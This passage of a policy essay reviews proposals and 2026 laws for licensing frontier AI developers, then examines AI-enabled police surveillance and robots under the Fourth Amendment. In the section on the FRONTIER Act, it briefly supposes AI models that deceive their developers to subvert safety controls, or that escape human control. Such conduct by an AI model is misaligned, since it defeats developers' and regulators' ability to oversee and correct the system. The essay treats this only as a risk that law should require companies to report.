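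Negligence law normally requires the victim to prove that the defendant was careless, which is hard when even the developer cannot explain what an AI system did. Many scholars the authors cite prefer strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. They argue that developers can anticipate and prevent harm better than victims can.

Strict liability works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $100 million. The company would have too little reason to prevent the disaster even if courts worked perfectly. This supports the authors' view that lawsuits cannot replace review in advance.

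The authors add that court filings could reveal training techniques and other sensitive information, and they suggest that judges sometimes review it in private. But too much secrecy would weaken the early warning they want lawsuits to provide.

### International tools and their precedents

Registries are probably the easiest place to start, because a single country can create one. The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, which held about 454,000 studies from over 200 countries when the authors wrote. It grew partly because medical journal editors began requiring registration. Another precedent, the Biosafety Clearing-House, shares information on genetically modified organisms under a 2000 treaty. An AI registry could list major developers and computing providers, and a similar system could take reports from whistleblowers. The registry need not be public, since the International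 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already analyzes sensitive nuclear information without disclosing it widely.

Harmonized standards give companies less reason to move to countries with weak rules. For example, the World Health Organization writes model standards for making medicines, and countries adopt them. Technology assessment is more modest because it informs regulators without requiring them to act. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes safety assessments of genetically modified crops, which give regulators a common set of facts. National rules on these crops still differ substantially, and the authors conclude that assessments may be necessary but not sufficient.

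Soft law consists of standards that are not legally binding. The authors' main precedent is the 1964 Helsinki guidelines on medical research with human subjects, which gained force when countries wrote them into law and journals refused research that did not follow them. Plenty of soft law on AI already exists, including an ethics recommendation that all 193 member states of UNESCO adopted. The authors concede that such principles are often vague and that the worst actors may not take part.

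The medical precedents worked partly because researchers need to publish, and AI companies have no similar need for a journal's approval. The authors mention government purchasing and insurance contracts, which could put some of the missing pressure on AI companies, though mainly on those that want government customers or insurance.

Hard law means binding agreements between states. The authors suggest that a treaty could begin with easy procedural duties, such as registering operators and auditing training runs, and add limits on AI systems later. An international body could coordinate standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel, or it could be modeled on the IAEA and inspect systems and restrict their use. The authors acknowledge that the nuclear comparison has limits. Inspectors can detect nuclear material, but developers might hide a training run by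 spreading it across many sites. Private companies build much of AI technology, and the IAEA had decades to close gaps in its oversight. A treaty can also leave oversight to its members, as the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention does by requiring states to ensure privacy, transparency and safety themselves.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the United States could lose an economic and military advantage. Arbel and colleagues agree that effective regulation will eventually need international cooperation, but they oppose waiting for it. They argue that cutting-edge research is mostly in the United States and China, that American law would show other countries the United States is committed to regulation, and that China was regulating AI development more actively than the United States when they wrote. They also cite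 the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can avoid a race to the bottom.

The point about China is weaker than it looks. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for some public services, but as the authors note, they do not apply to research, internal company use or the government itself. The rules would therefore not slow a military project. The two treaties are also imperfect precedents, because neither required a country to give up a technology it expected to decide a wider contest for power.

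The strength of this objection depends on how long a rule delays developers. A 2026 executive order invites them to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026). Even if that review were mandatory, it would do very little harm to a country with a comfortable lead. Requiring permission before every training run could do far more harm, because developers train many experimental models for each one they release. The objection is therefore strongest against the earliest stages of licensing, which are the most distinctive part of the authors' proposal.

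They suggest that the United States might also restrict chip sales to protect its lead or adopt a more cooperative policy with fewer restrictions, but they do not choose between the two. Any restrictions would need enforcement. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, which he said he had not known about.

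### The law in December 2026

No American law in force requires a license to train or release an advanced AI model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safeguards and outside audits and created a Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. States have since enacted milder laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those of California, New York and Illinois as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The details of the state laws below come from "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The details of the federal bills come from Hashim and colleagues.

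| Law or bill | Status | What it shares with the 2024 proposals | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Licensing, outside audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Registration of large developers, published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Licensing, outside audits |
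| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Licensing |
| EU AI Act | In force | Bans on some uses, risk assessment for the most capable general-purpose models | Licensing before training, military systems |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Approval before release, independent testing | Approval before training |
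| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposed in the House | Independent testing, power to block dangerous models | Licensing, binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government testing and standards, developer liability, possible limits on self-improvement | A general license |

None of the enacted laws forbids a developer to publish its weights or requires it to spend money on alignment research.

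The EU AI Act combines rules for AI applications, which it sorts by risk, with requirements for powerful general-purpose models. In 2024, the authors praised the political will behind the Act but complained that it did little about misalignment or self-improving systems. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the Act will reliably produce such reports.

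Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, Targeted News Service reported. It comes closest to the license the authors propose, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. But it requires approval only for release, so it would not have stopped the Hugging Face incident. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them even internally, so the evaluators could at least notice trouble earlier.

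The SAFE AI Act also matches the authors' concern about self-improving AI. Regulators could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. These requirements could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months. Two other proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), and a California package introduced on December 7 includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

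The FRONTIER Act is less demanding, but its original July version contained a reporting rule much like one the authors wanted. They had argued that governments should learn of laboratory accidents and deceptive models. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would have required a developer to report a loss of control, or a model that deceived the developer to subvert controls, even if no harm followed. But its standard for acceptable risk, whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, was far from maximin (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

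The bills will be hard to pass. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The executive order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Still, the president's AI task force has since told developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

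Lawmakers have moved closer to the authors' position on the role of states. The original FRONTIER Act was meant to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). But none of the three main bills now before Congress would preempt stronger state laws.

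## AI policing and the limits on government power

The main AI bills in Congress mostly regulate the companies that develop AI, but governments can also misuse it. In 2024, Arbel and colleagues, including Tokson, warned in a few paragraphs that facial recognition and AI monitoring could help dictators find dissenters, and that a few people in control of autonomous weapons could suppress protest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2025), which he wrote alone, Tokson argues that AI policing pushes governments toward authoritarian rule, and that judges should consider this when they decide what police may do.

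In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), a summary of the essay for general readers, Tokson begins with China, which analysts estimate has over half of the world's surveillance cameras. In Xinjiang province, cameras match the faces of Uyghurs, a persecuted Turkic minority, to photos that police took at mandatory "health checks". The system records when a Uyghur reaches the edge of their neighborhood.

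American police have some of the same technology. Chicago has a network of over forty thousand cameras, according to *Eagle Eyes* (McInerney, 2026). Police can search AI-processed video for a type of car or a piece of clothing, and software can flag a car that sits in a store's parking lot after closing time. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson said on a Center for Humane Technology podcast (2026) that about 300 American cities have real-time crime centers.

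### How automation concentrates power

Tokson's argument starts from the number of people a ruler needs to enforce orders. Suppose a police chief wants to break up a lawful protest against the mayor. If the job takes 300 officers, the chief has to find 300 people willing to do it. Drones and robots might reduce that number to 20 operators. At the extreme, Tokson writes, one person controlling an automated force could dominate an area without any human supporters.

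Machines also follow orders without hesitating. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in 2024, he sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and lawmakers barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. One opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson argues that a robot would have followed its orders and would not have told a journalist about them afterward, as human employees sometimes do to expose abuses.

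Watching a whole city used to require a huge police force, but cheap cameras and software have made it much less expensive. Police can analyze hours of protest footage in minutes and then track a participant long after the event, according to the Kiowa County Press article *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. People who expect this may stay home. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. His theory predicts this decline, but agencies that buy these systems may also be cracking down in other ways, so surveillance may not explain the whole effect.

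Pervasive surveillance makes selective enforcement easier. Nearly everyone speeds or jaywalks at some point. A system that records every violation could give police probable cause against almost every resident, and current law would let them arrest those people and search them and their cars. The government could choose to use this power only against its critics. Each arrest would look lawful on its own, so the abuse would be hard to prove.

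The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others. China was authoritarian long before it had facial recognition, so its example mainly shows that AI helps an existing regime keep control. The claim that AI could push a democracy toward authoritarianism is a forecast. South Korea is the most useful case because it was a democracy when its president tried to seize power, and soldiers' hesitation helped stop him. Soldiers elsewhere have fired on crowds, so such hesitation is an unreliable check, but a fully automated force would remove it.

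### Privacy and power

Most Fourth Amendment scholarship treats privacy as the amendment's main purpose. On that reading, a judge asks how much the police learned about a person's life. A smaller group of scholars, who focus on power, security and autonomy, thinks the amendment also exists to prevent authoritarian government. A judge who follows them asks how a police technique would affect people's freedom if it were used everywhere.

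The two readings can lead to different results. In *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, his 2026 review of Kerr's book, Tokson gives the example of an anonymous internet account. The subscriber's name, address and payment details reveal little about private life. But an owner who uses the account to criticize the government may have good reason to fear being identified. The Department of Homeland Security sent hundreds of requests for subscriber information about accounts whose owners had criticized Immigration and Customs Enforcement or posted the location of its agents. A privacy theory provides little basis for objecting to these requests. Tokson suggests that an anti-authoritarian approach might require the government to document some specific suspicion of a crime before making one.

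Tokson would not always require a warrant. The anti-authoritarian approach, as he presents it, brings more surveillance under judicial review but often demands less of the police than a warrant would. This compromise is practical because judges may be more willing to supervise a camera network if doing so doesn't shut it down.

Tokson's approach also has a legal difficulty. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures, and a court that finds neither has no obvious power under it to supervise the police. Tokson therefore needs judges to call some surveillance a search because of what it could become. But almost any technology, even an ordinary traffic camera, looks dangerous if a judge imagines the worst government using it everywhere. He answers that courts have to act early, because an automated system may already have a monopoly of force by the time its abuses are plain. That is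 persuasive for armed robots, but less so for a few dozen license plate readers, because a city can take those down.

### Rules for cameras and robots

For camera networks, Tokson suggests that courts might let police search past video after someone reports a crime, but only for places or people obviously implicated in it. Courts or legislatures could also limit these searches to serious crimes and forbid the software from generating its own crime reports. Police could then use the network to investigate a reported shooting, but not to search the city for unreported crimes.

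Police robots raise a different problem, because much of the law on police force assumes that officers are human and can be hurt. An officer may shoot in self-defense, but Tokson argues that a robot, which is property, should never use deadly force to defend itself. If deadly force is needed to protect a civilian from death or serious injury, he thinks a human operator should in most cases direct it manually. He would also sharply limit non-deadly force, since robots do not feel the pain, fear and confusion that help to excuse an officer's mistakes. By the same reasoning, a robot has much less need to pat people down for weapons or to conduct "protective sweeps", in which officers making an arrest check a house for people who might attack them.

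Police robots are still an early technology. New York has deployed a 400-pound cone-shaped robot with a 360-degree camera and 16 microphones, and about a dozen other departments use the same model. *Policing Police Robots* mentions that robots may keep officers out of volatile situations and make suspects less likely to get hurt, but it also raises new questions about how law and democratic norms should guide their use. Tokson's limits on force are one answer, though they could sacrifice some of the safety benefits. If a robot is not allowed to restrain a man with a knife, police may send armed officers who fear for their lives. A better rule might let robots use some non-deadly force when the only alternative is a human officer with a gun, and tightly restrict that force at protests.

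Tokson also wants judges to consider whether a human controls the robot and whether civilians helped write the rules for its use. By his own reasoning, though, human control helps less than it may appear to, because the number of people who can refuse an order also matters. If one loyal operator directs fifty robots, the police chief has only one person to persuade.

Tokson suggests that local civilian boards might decide which crimes AI systems can police, review complaints, or approve whole programs. Such a board could restrain a sheriff, but it would do much less against a national government with its own cameras and robots. A mayor who appoints the board's members could also choose allies.

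A case in *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* shows why any reviewer would need to know whether an identification came from facial recognition. The software matched Randal Reid to a thief on video, so police in Georgia arrested him for stealing purses in Louisiana, where he had never been. The detective told the judge only that "a credible source" had identified Reid. The judge signed the warrant, and Reid spent six days in jail. The police had followed the warrant procedure, but the judge could not question the match because the detective had not disclosed it.

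### One week on camera

Suppose Dana lives in a city with networked license plate readers. An officer who isn't investigating a crime types in her plate number and gets a record of where her car went that week. It shows her commute, two visits to a cancer clinic, a union meeting on Thursday, and her car parked near a protest on Saturday.

On the narrowest view of privacy, none of this is a search, because Dana drove on public streets where anyone could have read her plate. According to Tokson, Kerr's approach would leave both plate tracking and video from camera networks unprotected. On a broader view, privacy depends on what the whole week of sightings reveals. Tokson gives the example of a camera outside a house. Forty seconds of video reveals almost nothing, but forty years of it would plainly invade someone's privacy. Dana's record reveals her illness and her politics, although no single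 sighting does.

*Carpenter* supports the broader view, but its application depends on how complete the record is. If Dana makes four trips a day and passes three cameras on each, the network records her 12 times a day, or 84 times in the week. The phone records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 points a day, and they tracked the phone even when its owner got out of the car. A judge could reasonably find Dana's record too incomplete for *Carpenter* to apply. In a city with far more cameras and software that recognizes people on foot, the same judge should reach the opposite result.

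Tokson's anti-authoritarian approach doesn't depend on that count. He would ask courts to assume that the system will become pervasive and that police will use it aggressively. The officer's search would fail because nobody had reported a crime. If someone had burgled a shop on Wednesday night, police could check the cameras near the shop for that evening, possibly without a warrant, and they might see Dana's car. They could not look up her movements for the rest of the week unless something obviously tied her to the burglary.

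### What courts have decided

In a real case resembling Dana's, two residents sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its 176 plate readers, made by Flock Safety. The cameras record every passing vehicle's location, time and identifying details, and the city stores the data for weeks, according to the Cato Institute (2026). On January 27, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the cameras did not violate anyone's rights but warned that they could in the future, as reported in WHRO's *A federal judge ruled Norfolk’s Flock surveillance cameras don’t invade people’s privacy* (2026). The judge reasoned that the cameras did not capture the whole of people's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, which asks the Fourth Circuit to treat the program as a search. Another brief in the appeal, described in the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, emphasizes that police pool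 these records in large connected databases. If so, an officer in Norfolk can find out more than the city's 176 cameras record.

Federal courts have generally rejected challenges to license plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026). Some reason that a plate is in plain view, and others that the databases reveal less than the phone records in *Carpenter*. But several judges have warned that AI could change the result. One appeals court approved video from a pole camera while noting that facial recognition or automated tracking could build a much fuller picture of someone's life. A district judge thought such surveillance might someday go too far and asked when that would be.

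The best precedent for Dana comes from Baltimore, where police recorded a large area of the city from an airplane for 12 hours a day. The full Fourth Circuit held that under *Carpenter*, police needed a warrant for this. The same court is hearing the Norfolk appeal, so it will have to decide whether scattered cameras on the ground are more like aerial recording or more like an officer watching from a street corner.

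*Chatrie*, which the Supreme Court decided after these briefs and the May report, helps the residents somewhat. Police had sought only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), so the short duration of surveillance is now a weaker defense. But the case concerned records that people keep with a company. Justice Kagan wrote that people do not share private information "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Driving is just as ordinary, but everyone on the road can see a license plate.

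### When police can detect almost every crime

In his next article, *Artificial Intelligence and Near-Total Law Enforcement*, forthcoming in the Nebraska Law Review, Tokson imagines surveillance that detects virtually all crime outside the home. He thinks this could deter nearly all such crime, but could also threaten privacy and invite authoritarian abuse on an unprecedented scale. Legal Theory Blog's *Tokson on Artificial Intelligence and Near-Total Law Enforcement* (2026) reprints the abstract, which only outlines the argument. He presented the argument in a September keynote, according to Nebraska Law Review's *The Future of Civil Liberties in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and discussed it with the law professor Kevin Frazier in the October podcast *Scaling Laws Roadshow at Nebraska Law* (2026).

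Tokson argues that fully automated systems may get around the existing limits on pervasive surveillance. The abstract doesn't explain how, but his 2011 article suggests one way. If only a human observer can invade privacy, software could watch everyone all day without conducting a search, as long as no officer saw anything until the software detected a crime. Tokson's concern about government power would still apply, because the system could punish people even if no human had watched them.

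The article also analyzes the politics of policing everyone. Police have usually concentrated on a narrow set of suspects with little political influence, so most voters never felt the burden. If cameras fined every speeding driver, those voters would feel it and might demand lower fines or fewer cameras. Such pressure would be a safeguard, and it would weaken one argument for judicial protection, that unpopular groups cannot protect themselves through elections. But it works only if the government enforces the law as broadly as it detects offenses. Most voters would be unaffected if the government recorded everyone's offenses but prosecuted only its critics.

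Near-total enforcement also challenges the theory behind the amendment. Kerr argues that when technology greatly expands government power, courts should tighten the rules to restore the earlier balance. A system that detects every street crime looks like the clearest case for doing so, except that under the earlier balance many robbers escaped because police could not be everywhere, and it is hard to see why the Constitution should preserve that. Tokson says he looks for new justifications for a judicial role. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, an earlier thought experiment about an all-seeing "Watcher", raises the same question of how power would shift between courts and lawmakers.

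He ends the article with proposals meant to secure many of the benefits while reducing the risks, though the abstract doesn't list them. His 2025 suggestions may not match these proposals. One was a rule against software that generates its own crime reports, which would largely prevent near-total enforcement because police would again have to wait for someone to report a crime. To keep the benefits he now describes, he would probably have to relax that rule for at least some serious offenses.

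### The case for automated enforcement

The benefits could be large. Lehman's *In Defense of Flock* argues that police cameras can make criminal justice both fairer and less punitive. The argument about punishment relies on a standard finding in criminology that the certainty of getting caught is a powerful deterrent. If police catch one car thief in ten and the sentence is 20 months, the average thief can expect two months in prison per theft. If police caught eight in ten, a sentence of two and a half months would produce the same expected punishment. This would probably deter more thefts and leave fewer victims, because certainty tends to matter more than severity.

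The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, says its cameras have helped solve 15 murders, 17 kidnappings and 172 missing-persons cases since 2024, according to a column in Jewish World Review. These are the office's own figures, and they don't show how many of the cases it would have solved without the cameras. Still, solving a few murders that would otherwise have gone unsolved is a serious benefit to weigh against a risk of future abuse.

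Automation may also reduce bias. An officer who chooses which driver to stop can act on the driver's race, whereas a plate reader checks every car that passes. Fox (2026), in *The Digital Panopticon*, replies that this replaces human bias with software errors. He cites Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother who spent more than five months in jail after facial recognition linked her to a crime in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. He adds that officers have used location databases to stalk former partners, and that audit logs record this abuse but don't prevent it.

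More accurate software could resolve the complaint about errors, but it would worsen the problem Tokson raises because it would also be better at finding dissenters. His point about selective enforcement is the stronger reply on bias. Cameras can detect offenses evenly, but people still decide where to install them and whom to prosecute. A law requiring the same automatic fine for every detected offense would remove much of that discretion, but it would also require universal enforcement, which many people would find oppressive.

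Opponents can accept all of this and still prefer legislatures to judges. A legislature can set a retention period, list the crimes that justify a search, pay for audits, and change the rules when the technology changes. A court has to wait for a lawsuit and then rule on the system in that case. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* seven years after the 2019 robbery. Congress has acted before. The Congressional Research Service points to the Stored Communications Act, which limits when companies may disclose customers' messages and records, and notes that some federal judges have suggested new privacy legislation. Rep. Tim Burchett has introduced a bill that would ban federal agencies from buying or accessing systems like Flock's, and Chandler, Arizona, has stopped using its plate readers.

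This is a good argument for legislation, and Tokson partly accepts it, since he addresses several of his proposals to lawmakers and local boards as well as courts. But it is a weaker argument for keeping judges out. Lawmakers may not know what police are doing, especially when agencies hide their methods, and a legislature has little reason to restrict cameras that its own party controls. A court can act on a single resident's complaint even if most voters like the system, and just two people brought the Norfolk case.
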